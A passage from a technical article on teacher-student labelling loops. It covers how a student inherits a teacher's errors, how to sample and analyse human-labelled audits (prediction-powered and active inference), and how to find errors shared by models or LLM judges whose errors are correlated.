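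The available figures are second-hand. PulseAugur's *Google AI develops active learning to cut LLM training data by 10,000x*, a machine-written summary, reports that the experiments cut the training data from 100,000 examples to under 500 and raised agreement with experts by up to 65%. That reduction is a little over 200-fold, well short of the 10,000 in the title. A relative gain of 65% is also hard to interpret without the starting value, since it could take kappa from 0.30 to about 0.50, or from 0.50 to 0.83.

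Reviewing cases near a boundary is a good use of experts' time, but this rule would probably miss the middle of a blind spot. If the model labels all the jokes as threats, and their nearest neighbours are real threats with the same label, positive and negative labels don't overlap there, so the experts might see only a few jokes at the edge.

Suppose the engineers in the invented loop can get 500 human labels before the first round. If they use them on cases where the teacher and student disagree, 24.8% of the teacher's labels are wrong, so people correct about 124. If they use them on random cases, people correct about 25. But about half of those 25 are errors that the student already shares, and the disagreements contain none of these.

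Delaying human labeling raises the share of student–teacher disagreements with wrong labels, but it makes the disagreements less useful for finding the teacher's errors. By round 2, about 75% of the disagreements have wrong labels, so 500 human labels would correct about 374. But only 900 of the teacher's 5,000 errors still appear as disagreements, because the student has learned to repeat the other 4,100.

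### Changing the teacher, or trusting it less

Taking a majority vote among several teachers can remove their scattered errors. If three teachers are each wrong on 5% of yes/no cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 0.7%. If each is still wrong on 5%, but 3% of cases fall in a blind spot they all share and only their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 3.1%, and 96% of its errors are in the blind spot. The vote removes most of the scattered errors, which correct labels on similar cases could have outweighed anyway, and leaves the consistent errors that a student learns most easily.

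More teachers therefore help only as far as their errors differ. Choosing a teacher from another model family doesn't guarantee different errors or better judgment. In Heakl and colleagues' comparison, the checker that agreed least with the others came from a different family, and it accepted 5.7% of the planted errors, the most of any checker. When teachers disagree, sending the case to a person is safer than taking the majority's answer, for the same reason that it is worth having a person review the student's disagreements. Keeping the teacher fixed, as in some of the loops above, stops new errors from feeding back but doesn't correct the errors it started with.

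The other option is to keep the teacher but limit its influence where it is unreliable, as Lukasik and colleagues did with a separate weight for each class. Doing this for individual examples is harder than it sounds. In *Exploring the Knowledge Transferred by Response-Based Teacher-Student Distillation*, Song, Gong and colleagues (2023) took training images on which the student gave the true class more probability than the teacher did, and replaced the teacher's soft label with one that gives the true class 0.99. They did this first where the teacher's top answer was right, then where it was wrong.

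Overriding the teacher helped when its predictions were correct but had low confidence. On ImageNet, doing so in these cases raised two students' accuracy by 1.3 and 2.0 points. When the teacher was wrong, overriding it raised accuracy on the training images but lowered it on the test images. Song and colleagues conclude that students should keep learning from the teacher's wrong predictions, and suggest that the images it gets wrong lie near boundaries that help the student generalize.

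This doesn't necessarily contradict the case for limiting the teacher, because the errors are unusual. The teacher got these images wrong even after training on them with their labels, so many are probably ambiguous or badly labelled, and a soft label that spreads its probability may describe them better than a single class does. A blind spot in an unlabelled pool may instead contain cases whose right answer is obvious to a person. Song and colleagues also measured average accuracy, whereas Lukasik and colleagues' weights mainly helped the worst classes. Both methods need true labels, so Song and colleagues' method is no easier to use on newly mined cases.

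### What the remedies cost in human labels

The counts below come from different tasks, so they indicate roughly how much each remedy requires but can't be used to rank the remedies by efficiency.

| Remedy | Human labels used | Wrong labels it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | None if the share of wrong labels is known | Consistent errors that both networks learn early |
| Reducible-loss selection | 25,000 held-out images for CIFAR-10 | Errors in the held-out labels, and in kinds of case the held-out set barely contains |
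| Anchors in R-Few | At most 2,320 or 11,600 | Consistent errors of the solver on topics the anchors don't cover |
| Program-computed answers | None for training, but 70 hand-written families of templates | Misreadings that the checker also accepts |
| Experts on boundary cases, Google | Under 500 | Confident errors away from the boundary |
| Several teachers | None | Errors that most of the teachers share |
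| Overriding the teacher's soft labels | A true label for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images | Errors in the true labels themselves |

Co-teaching and voting among teachers require few extra resources because they compare only models and the labels already in the loop. If all of these agree on a wrong answer, the comparison can't detect the error. Programs avoid this problem in the calculation but not in the input record. The other remedies add outside labels, which can correct such an error only if some of them cover examples where it occurs.

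The same human labels can serve several of these purposes. The messaging service could use its 2,000 seed messages as anchors in one loop and as the held-out set for reducible-loss selection in another. But once those labels have influenced training, the engineers can no longer use them to measure the student's errors independently, so they need a separate sample for the audit.

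## How should a human-labelled audit be sampled and read?

The number of human labels an audit needs depends on what the engineers want to know and on which cases people label. The invented five-round loop is a convenient test of different designs because its true errors follow from simple arithmetic. The student is wrong on 4.4% of cases at round 2 and 4.7% at round 4, while the teacher's labels put its error at 1.2% and 0.3%. A good audit would therefore tell the engineers to stop at round 2. (The calculations below treat the pool of 100,000 cases as typical of future traffic, so that the same percentages hold for fresh cases.)

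### What a random sample can measure

The simplest audit is to have people label a random sample of cases and then count the student's wrong answers. If the true error rate is $p$, the standard error of the estimate from $n$ labels is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 labels and an error rate of 4.4%, that is about 0.65 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 3.1% to 5.7%. This is precise enough to show that the teacher-scored figure of 1.2% is far too low, but much too coarse to tell 4.4% from 4.7%.

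Suppose the engineers want an 80% chance of detecting that rise with a test at the usual 5% significance level. If they draw a separate sample for each round, each sample needs

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_2(1-p_2)+p_4(1-p_4)}{(p_4-p_2)^2}$$

labels, where $p_2$ and $p_4$ are the error rates at rounds 2 and 4. Using the unrounded rates, that comes to about 84,000 per round.

It is much cheaper to follow the same cases through both rounds. A human label belongs to the message, so it is still good after the engineers retrain the student. Most cases also get the same answer from both students and cancel out of the comparison. If $c$ is the share of cases on which the two students differ, the requirement becomes

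$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{c}{(p_4-p_2)^2}$$

Here $c$ is 0.87%, which gives about 8,400 labels, and these serve both rounds.

A random sample measures drift better. Among 1,000 random cases, the teacher is wrong on about 50. The student repeats about 25 of those errors at round 0, 41 at round 2 and 47 at round 4. The rise from 25 to 47 is clear, even though the same 1,000 labels can't show whether round 4 is worse than round 2 overall. The rise from 41 to 47 is less certain because it rests on about six cases that all moved the same way, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

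### Checking only the answers that changed

In the paired audit of 8,400 cases, the two students differ on only about 73, and only those cases affect the comparison. The engineers can find them without human labels by running both students on every message, then send only the messages where the answers differ to people for labelling. On a yes/no task, exactly one of the two answers is right, so each human label shows whether the change fixed an error or introduced one.

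Between rounds 2 and 4, the student changes its answer on 868 cases. It corrects 292 errors and makes 576 new ones, so 66% of the changes are for the worse. If people labelled 100 randomly chosen changed cases, they would find about 66 changes for the worse, compared with 50 if corrections and new errors were equally common. Finding 61 or more would be significant at the 5% level, and the audit has about a 90% chance of reaching that number.

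The same labels also give the size of the change in errors. If a share $w$ of the $C$ changes are for the worse, the number of errors rises by $C(2w-1)$. With 868 changes and $w = 0.66$, the error rate rises by 0.28 points, with a standard error of about 0.08 points from 100 labels. A random sample of 1,000 answers estimates the error rate itself with a standard error eight times as large.

| Rounds compared | Answers changed | Changed for the worse | Share for the worse |
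|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 7,080 | 1,000 | 14% |
| 1 and 2 | 1,816 | 600 | 33% |
| 2 and 3 | 603 | 360 | 60% |
| 3 and 4 | 265 | 216 | 82% |
| 2 and 4 | 868 | 576 | 66% |

If the teacher did the checking, it would mark all of these changes as improvements, because each change in this example moves the student towards the teacher's answer.

The test has two limits. It measures the direction and size of the change in error but not the level of error, because it leaves out cases that both students get wrong. It also treats every changed answer as a result of what the student learned in the round, when a different random start or order of training examples can also change answers. This is known as churn, and some churn is likely in a loop that trains a fresh student every round, as LLM2LLM does.

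Suppose churn changes another 1,000 answers between rounds 2 and 4, half for the better and half for the worse. Then 1,076 of 1,868 changes, or 58%, would be for the worse, and the test would need about 340 labels instead of about 70 for an 80% chance of detecting the harm. Engineers can estimate churn without human labels by training the round-2 student twice with different random seeds and counting the answers that differ. They could also train several students per round and compare the majority answers, which should cancel much of the churn but would take several times as much training compute.

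On tasks with more than two classes, a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy, so the engineers can leave it out of the count.

### Disagreements and weighted samples

Auditing only the cases where the teacher and student disagree is a good way to find errors early in the loop, but it misses most of them by round 4, when only 336 disagreements remain. If people labelled all 336, they would find 324 of the teacher's 5,000 errors and 12 of the student's roughly 4,690. The other 4,676 errors are in the agreement set, where both models give the same wrong answer.

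An engineer could also misread the result, because the student repeats 94% of the teacher's errors but is right in 96% of the disagreements. Someone who looked only at the disagreements might conclude that the student had surpassed its teacher and needed no further checking.

An audit can still include extra disagreements if it corrects for having done so. In stratified sampling, the engineers divide the pool into groups and sample each at its own rate. They then weight every labelled case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If $\pi_i$ is that chance for case $i$, $Y_i$ is 1 when the student is wrong and 0 when it is right, and the pool has $N$ cases, the estimated error rate is

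$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

At round 2, the pool contains 1,204 disagreements and 98,796 agreements. If people label 500 of each, they find about 126 student errors among the disagreements and 21 among the agreements. The raw share of errors in the labelled cases is 14.7%, more than three times the true figure. With weighting, each labelled disagreement counts as 2.4 cases and each labelled agreement as about 198, and the estimate averages 4.4%.

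Weighting removes the bias, but the audit is still less precise than a random sample. Its standard error is 0.88 points, compared with 0.65 for 1,000 purely random labels, because half the labels went to a group that makes up 1.2% of the pool. The most precise estimate of total error comes from allocating labels in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of $Y$ within it. That would put 26 labels on disagreements and 974 on agreements, and give a standard error of 0.64, only slightly better than random sampling. A large sample of disagreements is useful for correcting labels, but it does little to help measure the student's total error.

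### Combining human labels with the teacher's

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a few human labels with many from a model. The method computes an estimate from the model's labels on all the data, then uses the human-labelled cases to measure the estimate's error and subtracts it.

To apply this to the student's error rate, let $F_i$ be 1 when the student is wrong by the teacher's label, and $Y_i$ be 1 when it is wrong by the human label. With $N$ cases in the pool and $n$ random cases in the audit, the estimate is

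$$\hat p_{PP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - F_i)$$

Measured against the teacher's labels, the student's error at round 4 is 0.34%. In an audit of 1,000 cases, people would find about 47 student errors, compared with about 3 using the teacher's labels. Adding the difference, about 4.35 points, gives a corrected estimate of 4.69%. This estimate is right on average however bad the teacher is, because the correction offsets any bias in the teacher-based estimate.

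Whether the method saves labels depends on its variance, which is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-F)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{N}$$

The second term is negligible for a large pool, so the comparison with plain human labelling depends only on $\mathrm{Var}(Y-F)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. In a yes/no task, $Y$ and $F$ differ exactly where the teacher is wrong, and $Y-F$ is $+1$ if the student repeats the error and $-1$ if it avoids it. The average of $(Y-F)^2$ therefore equals the teacher's error rate, 0.05, in every round, however good the student becomes.

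At round 0 the student is wrong on 10.1% of cases, so plain labelling has a variance of 0.091 per label. The prediction-powered estimate has a variance of 0.050, so it needs 45% fewer labels for the same precision. By round 4 plain labelling has the lower variance, at 0.045 compared with 0.048. The teacher's labels now carry no useful information about the student's errors. The student is wrong on 3.6% of the cases where it disagrees with the teacher's label, compared with 4.7% of the whole pool.

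Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with weak predictions by multiplying the teacher's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\right), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,F)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the plain average of the human labels. The best weight $\lambda^*$ falls from about 0.72 at round 0 to −0.01 at round 4, where the tuned version gives the teacher almost no weight. The table gives the variance per human label for an effectively unlimited pool. The last column is for sampling disagreements and agreements separately, with the best split between them.

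| Round | Correlation of $Y$ and $F$ | Plain labelling | Prediction-powered | Tuned | Stratified by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.091 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

At round 0, the tuned method halves the number of human labels needed, but even a rough estimate would show that the student is improving at that stage. From round 2 onwards, when the engineers have to decide whether to stop and most need a precise audit, no estimate based on the teacher's labels does noticeably better than plain human labelling.

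Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, derived a limit on how many true labels a model judge can save and found that the savings in practice were smaller still. According to the summary in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), a judge that is only as accurate as the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of true labels needed. The example is consistent with this limit, since teacher and student are about equally accurate at round 1 and the tuned method saves 13%.

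The tuned method can also do worse than plain labelling when the audit is small. The original claim that it always improves on plain labelling holds only as the number of labels grows large. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when engineers estimate $\lambda$ from the same $n$ human labels used in the audit, and the data are normally distributed, the tuned estimate beats plain labelling only if the correlation between the two kinds of label exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. Errors are yes/no rather than normally distributed, so this threshold is only a guide. With 50 labels it is 0.14, above the example's correlation of 0.11 at round 2. With 1,000 labels it is 0.03, and the correlations at rounds 3 and 4 are still below it.

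The loss from tuning is small in a large audit. Using the same labels to choose $\lambda$ and to compute the estimate is a more serious problem, because it tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues describe a remedy called cross-fitting, which splits the human labels in half, chooses $\lambda$ on one half, computes the estimate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Cross-fitting raises the threshold for normal data slightly, to $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$.

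### Choosing audit cases by expected error

Prediction-powered inference leaves the choice of cases to chance. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each case its own probability $\pi_i$ of going to a person and weight the corrections accordingly:

$$\hat p_\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(F_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-F_i)\right)$$

Here $\xi_i$ is 1 if a person labels the case and 0 if not. If every case is equally likely to be labelled, this reduces to the prediction-powered estimate. The variance is lowest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to the square root of the expected value of $(Y_i-F_i)^2$, given what the engineers know about the case before labelling it. In a yes/no audit of a student, that expected value is the chance that the teacher is wrong. The ideal audit would therefore concentrate on the teacher's errors, but nobody knows which cases those are.

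The usual substitute is the model's uncertainty. For a yes/no classifier that gives "yes" the probability $p(x)$, Zrnic and Candès use $u(x) = 2\min\{p(x),\,1-p(x)\}$. They tested this on a Pew survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, using a model that predicted from respondents' backgrounds whether they approved of each candidate's messaging. To estimate Joe Biden's approval rate with a confidence interval of the same width, active sampling needed over 85% fewer responses than plain random sampling and about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference. On census data, where a second model learned to predict the size of the first one's errors, the savings were around 80% over random sampling and over 60% compared with prediction-powered inference.

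Those savings depend on the model being uncertain where it makes errors, but in a blind spot it is confidently wrong. Suppose the engineers label 1% of the pool, the teacher's average uncertainty is 0.1, and it gives its wrong answers with 99.5% confidence, so that $u$ is 0.01 on all of them. Each teacher error then has a one in 1,000 chance of being labelled by a person, compared with one in 100 under uniform sampling, and each error sampled counts as 1,000 cases in the estimate. The standard error of the estimated error rate rises from 0.7 percentage points with uniform sampling to 2.2.

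An audit sample can also miss a small blind spot entirely. If the blind spot covers 500 of the 100,000 cases, uncertainty sampling has about a 60% chance of selecting none of them, compared with under 1% for uniform sampling.

Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing the two rules:

$$\pi^{(\tau)}(x) = (1-\tau)\,\pi(x) + \tau\,\frac{n}{N}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels the engineers can afford. With $\tau = 0.5$, which they use by default when the model keeps learning during the audit, the standard error in the blind-spot example falls to 0.95 points, and the chance of missing the 500 cases to about 6%. That is still worse than uniform sampling. The authors also found that active sampling could do worse than prediction-powered inference when the model had trained on only ten examples, although retraining it as survey responses came in solved the problem.

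Later work treats unreliable uncertainty scores as the method's main weakness. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor scores can give noisy estimates and wide intervals, and that scores become miscalibrated when the data differ from the model's training data. Mined cases may well differ in that way. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn a smooth rule that turns scores into sampling probabilities, chosen to minimise variance, instead of using the scores directly as sampling rates.

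*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to decide which cases to audit. Its method estimates how much human labels vary among cases with given language-model judgments, and audits more heavily where they vary most. It samples uniformly until at least 30 labels are available, and every case always has a minimum chance of selection. Human labels are a better basis for sampling than the teacher's confidence because they can expose a confident error. But the method has to find a few examples of a blind spot before it can learn to audit it more heavily, and until then it relies on the minimum chance of selection to find them.

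Engineers can test any of these designs on data that people have already labelled. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) compared five methods on seven datasets this way. For most of the datasets, it repeated the audit with 1,000 random seeds and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value. For a mining loop, the test data should include kinds of cases that the teacher gets confidently wrong, or uncertainty sampling will look safer than it is.

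### Keeping the audit independent

Annotators should label each case without seeing the teacher's answer. Suppose they do see it, and accept it in 30% of the cases where it is wrong. They would then measure the student's error as 3.44% instead of 4.40% at round 2, and as 3.38% instead of 4.69% at round 4. The student has become worse, but the audit shows a slight improvement because more of the student's errors now match the teacher's. Accepting a quarter of the teacher's wrong answers is enough to hide the rise. For the same reason, annotators in the changed-answer test shouldn't know which answer is new.

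In some workplaces, annotators have AI assistance. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies how to pay for careful work when people can rely on AI. Its approach includes sentinel tasks, on which the assistant deliberately shows a wrong label. Labellers who copy the assistant get these tasks wrong, so the tasks provide a direct measure of copying. This is a useful check, but turning the assistance off is simpler for an audit.

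The teacher also shouldn't determine which cases count as trustworthy. *AURA* (2026), which presents a method for auditing model judges with few human labels, warns that an audit can preserve and amplify a judge's bias if it starts from groups of cases the judge helped define and keeps those groups fixed. The teacher's scores can still be used to set sampling rates if every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the estimate is weighted to account for those chances.

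Audit cases have to stay out of the student's training set, the examples in the teacher's prompt, the seeds for teacher-written variants and the held-out set for reducible-loss selection. Suppose the engineers add the 1,000 audit cases to the training data with their human labels, and the student learns those cases but nothing more general. Its error rate on the audit set falls from 4.7% to zero, but its errors on the whole pool fall only from 4,688 cases to 4,641. Prediction-powered inference has the same requirement, because its guarantee assumes that the model supplying the predictions is independent of the audit data.

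This rule keeps engineers from training on the human-labelled errors from a blind spot, which are also the most valuable training data they have. They can use those errors if they retire the whole audit batch and draw a new one. Moving only the errors into training would leave an audit set made up of cases the student already gets right. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) describe a method that uses one set of human labels both to train the model that supplies the predictions and to correct its bias. They found it consistently more powerful than setting some labels aside for training. The method doesn't make the labels safe for training the student whose error the audit is measuring.

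A fixed audit set also goes out of date as the traffic changes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a study of direct and model-assisted human auditing, states that its analysis assumes representative sampling and doesn't fully model a shift in the data. Every calculation here has the same limitations. One compromise is to keep part of the audit set fixed, so that successive students are tested on the same cases, and to replace the rest with recent traffic each round.

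Looking at the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the engineers compare four pairs of rounds and test each at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is 19%. Testing each at 1.25% keeps that chance at or below 5%. If the engineers pick the round with the lowest audited error, luck probably made that error look lower than it is, so they need to measure it again on cases they didn't use to make the choice.

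Engineers may also check the results during a single audit and stop labelling once the answer seems clear, but an ordinary 95% interval isn't valid if they do. Gao and colleagues construct a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so the engineers can stop whenever they like. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models, their method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative tested. An ordinary random sample that the engineers check only once needs at most about 385 labels for a 95% interval of that width, so being able to stop at any time more than doubles the number of labels needed. A confidence sequence also applies to only one fixed quantity, and each retrained student has a new error rate, so comparisons between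 rounds still need their own correction.

The audit should report results by subgroup as well as overall, because an overall error rate would hide losses on the worst classes like those that Lukasik and colleagues found. Random sampling gives too few labels for rare subgroups. If jokes phrased as threats make up 0.5% of messages, a random sample of 1,000 contains about five. The engineers could instead label 100 such jokes and use inverse-probability weights when they combine the groups. If the student gets all 100 right, its error rate on those jokes is probably below 3%. A significance test is unnecessary if it gets 90 wrong. The engineers should list the groups before seeing the results. If they test twenty groups at the 5% level, they should expect about one false alarm.

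Finally, the engineers should decide before the audit which result will stop the loop. Otherwise they may respond to a disappointing result by running another round, especially when every teacher-scored measure is still improving. A rule that requires strong evidence of harm before stopping can often let a harmful loop continue. Suppose people label 100 changed answers after each round, and the loop stops only if at least 61 changes are for the worse, the threshold for statistically significant harm. Between rounds 2 and 3 the true share is 60%, so the loop would stop only about 43% of the time.

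Suppose the loop continues only if at most 40 of the 100 changes are for the worse. The first round almost certainly passes, the second passes about 94% of the time, and the third almost never passes. Under this rule, which takes 300 human labels in total, the engineers will usually return to the round-2 student, the best one the loop produced. Churn would push the share of changes for the worse towards 50% in each round and make the loop stop too early, so the engineers should measure churn before they set the threshold.

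## Can an audit find the errors that teacher and student share?

At round 4 of the invented loop, teacher and student share 4,676 errors. Comparing their answers can't reveal these errors, but a random sample of 1,000 cases on which the two agree would contain about 47 of them, which is enough to estimate the total. The engineers also need to know what the errors have in common before they can fix them.

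It is harder to find out what kinds of messages the teacher and student both get wrong. Suppose 500 of the shared errors are jokes phrased as threats. About five of the 47 errors in the sample will then be such jokes, and a careful reader might notice the pattern. If there are only 50 such errors, the chance that the sample contains even one is about 40%. Searching for such a group usually takes fewer labels than drawing a random sample large enough to catch it. But the engineers search where errors seem likely, so their success rate doesn't show how common the errors are, and they still need the random sample to estimate that.

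Shared errors often have something in common. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems on which four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Four of the six were genuine errors, and each came from a convention or assumption that all the models followed. In one, every model gave an energy change per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes/no questions about writing systems, found 172 that all four got wrong, and sorted them by the feature in question and the direction of the mistake. Both studies had an answer key for every question, which the engineers of a mining loop don't have.

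### Paying people to find confident errors

Random inspection is a slow way to find a classifier's worst mistakes when the content it looks for is rare. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, people would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it missed. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

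In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to look for pages that a classifier got wrong. They needed several attempts to get the payments right. At first, workers earned a cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error that trusted judges confirmed. The verdicts took minutes or hours, so workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The next version showed them the classifier's answer at once. Many then submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easy to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Attenberg and colleagues therefore split the task by type of error and made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence, so that only a completely confident mistake earned the full 50 cents.

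For hate speech, the classifier had mislabeled 27% of the submitted pages, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had marked as harmless with 100% confidence.

The percentages may overstate how efficient the workers were. Workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so the 27% excludes pages they tried but didn't submit, while the random sample counts every page. The confident errors are better evidence for the method, since the classifier was only narrowly wrong in most of the random sample's errors.

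Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors formed patterns. Using only the errors that workers had found, they trained a new model to separate the offensive pages that the classifier had passed from the harmless ones it had flagged. The new model did well on errors held back from its training, which isolated oddities wouldn't allow. It did badly on the errors from the random sample, so the two methods had found different kinds of mistake. (Some of the regularity may come from workers who found one trick and repeated it.)

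In a teacher–student loop, engineers could pay workers for messages on which both models confidently give the same wrong answer. The workers can't browse private messages, so they would have to write their own. Their examples can reveal a blind spot, but can't show that real users send such messages. The engineers would still have to search the pool for similar messages and have people label them.

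Later projects varied the method. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public contest in 2020 that rewarded people for finding photographs that image classifiers mislabelled. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that learns simple rules to approximate a model's confident predictions, then gives workers a rule to challenge.

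### Searching group by group

An algorithm can also direct the search, leaving people only to label the cases it picks. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, start with the cases that a model confidently assigns to one class, such as "threat". They divide these into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores, and give each group a short description. The algorithm has people label one case from every group, then keeps choosing the group with the highest value of

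$$\bar u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar u_i$ is the average reward from group $i$ so far (roughly, the share of its labelled cases that were errors), $n_i$ is the number of labels spent on the group, and $t$ is the total number of labels. The second term favors groups that people have barely checked. This is a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, because the player must divide a budget between machines with unknown payouts. (The full version also allows for groups running out of cases.)

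Suppose people have labelled 200 messages. One group has six errors in ten labels and scores 0.60 + 1.03 = 1.63. Another has no errors in two labels and scores 2.30, so the algorithm checks it next. Its score falls below the first group's after about four labels without an error. With a hundred groups, the search therefore uses several hundred labels before it can concentrate on the worst ones.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on models with known gaps in their training. One classifier was trained only on black dogs and non-black cats, so it confidently mistook white and brown dogs for cats. The algorithm often sampled the groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and rarely sampled the white cats. On these images it did better than random sampling, choosing the cases the classifier was least confident about, or choosing the cases least like the training data.

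The test conditions favored the method, though. The budget was 20% of the confident cases, which could mean close to 20,000 labels in the invented pool. The test counted any confidence above 0.65 as high, and the missing dogs made up far more than 0.5% of the data. The method also relies on errors forming clusters that the available features can describe. If the features put jokes and real threats in the same group, the algorithm can't separate them. Features taken from the teacher are risky because the teacher may represent the jokes as threats.

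Slice discovery looks for patterns in errors that people have already labelled. A slice is a group of cases with something in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that turns images and text into vectors in the same space. It groups inputs by their vectors, true labels and predictions, then looks for a phrase whose vector matches each group with a high error rate.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the slice in 36% of the settings, while earlier methods found it in 23% at most, and it produced the slice's exact name in 35%. They also note that earlier methods often returned groups that didn't match any concept an expert would recognize.

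A slice is therefore only a hypothesis until people check new cases from it. Suppose a method flags "jokes about television" as a weak slice, and people label 30 such messages that were not used to find it. If the slice were no worse than the rest of the pool, they would find five or more errors only about 1% of the time. People must provide the labels both for finding the slice and for checking it, because shared errors would count as correct under the teacher's labels.

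### Can another model replace the people?

Since human labels are the main cost of these searches, engineers may want another language model to do the checking. Whether that works depends on how often it repeats the teacher's errors. If both models are wrong on a share $e$ of yes/no cases and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of the teacher's errors that the checking model repeats is

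$$e + \rho\,(1-e)$$

An auditor with an error rate of $e = 0.05$ repeats 5% of the teacher's errors if the two err independently, but 58% if their errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.56$. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which it used to judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right on 91–93% of the 400 pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation estimate is based on only a few dozen errors per model, and its 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.68.

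Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

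Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. A teacher that scores its student's test answers has the same bias.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. It is

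$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, computed from the probabilities that the models give each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly with full confidence. They would both be right on 64% by chance and would choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. If they actually agree on 75%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.28.

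Goel and colleagues had 9 judge models score 39 other models, and the judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves (the average correlation was 0.84). Part of this preference was deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. But when they controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges were still between 0.35 and 0.65. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. In training, a strong student gained less from a weaker teacher's labels when the two models made similar mistakes.

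Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. A panel of $n$ judges with average error correlation $\rho$ carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels shopping data, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) report this figure for their panels, as do Hossain and colleagues.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
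|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

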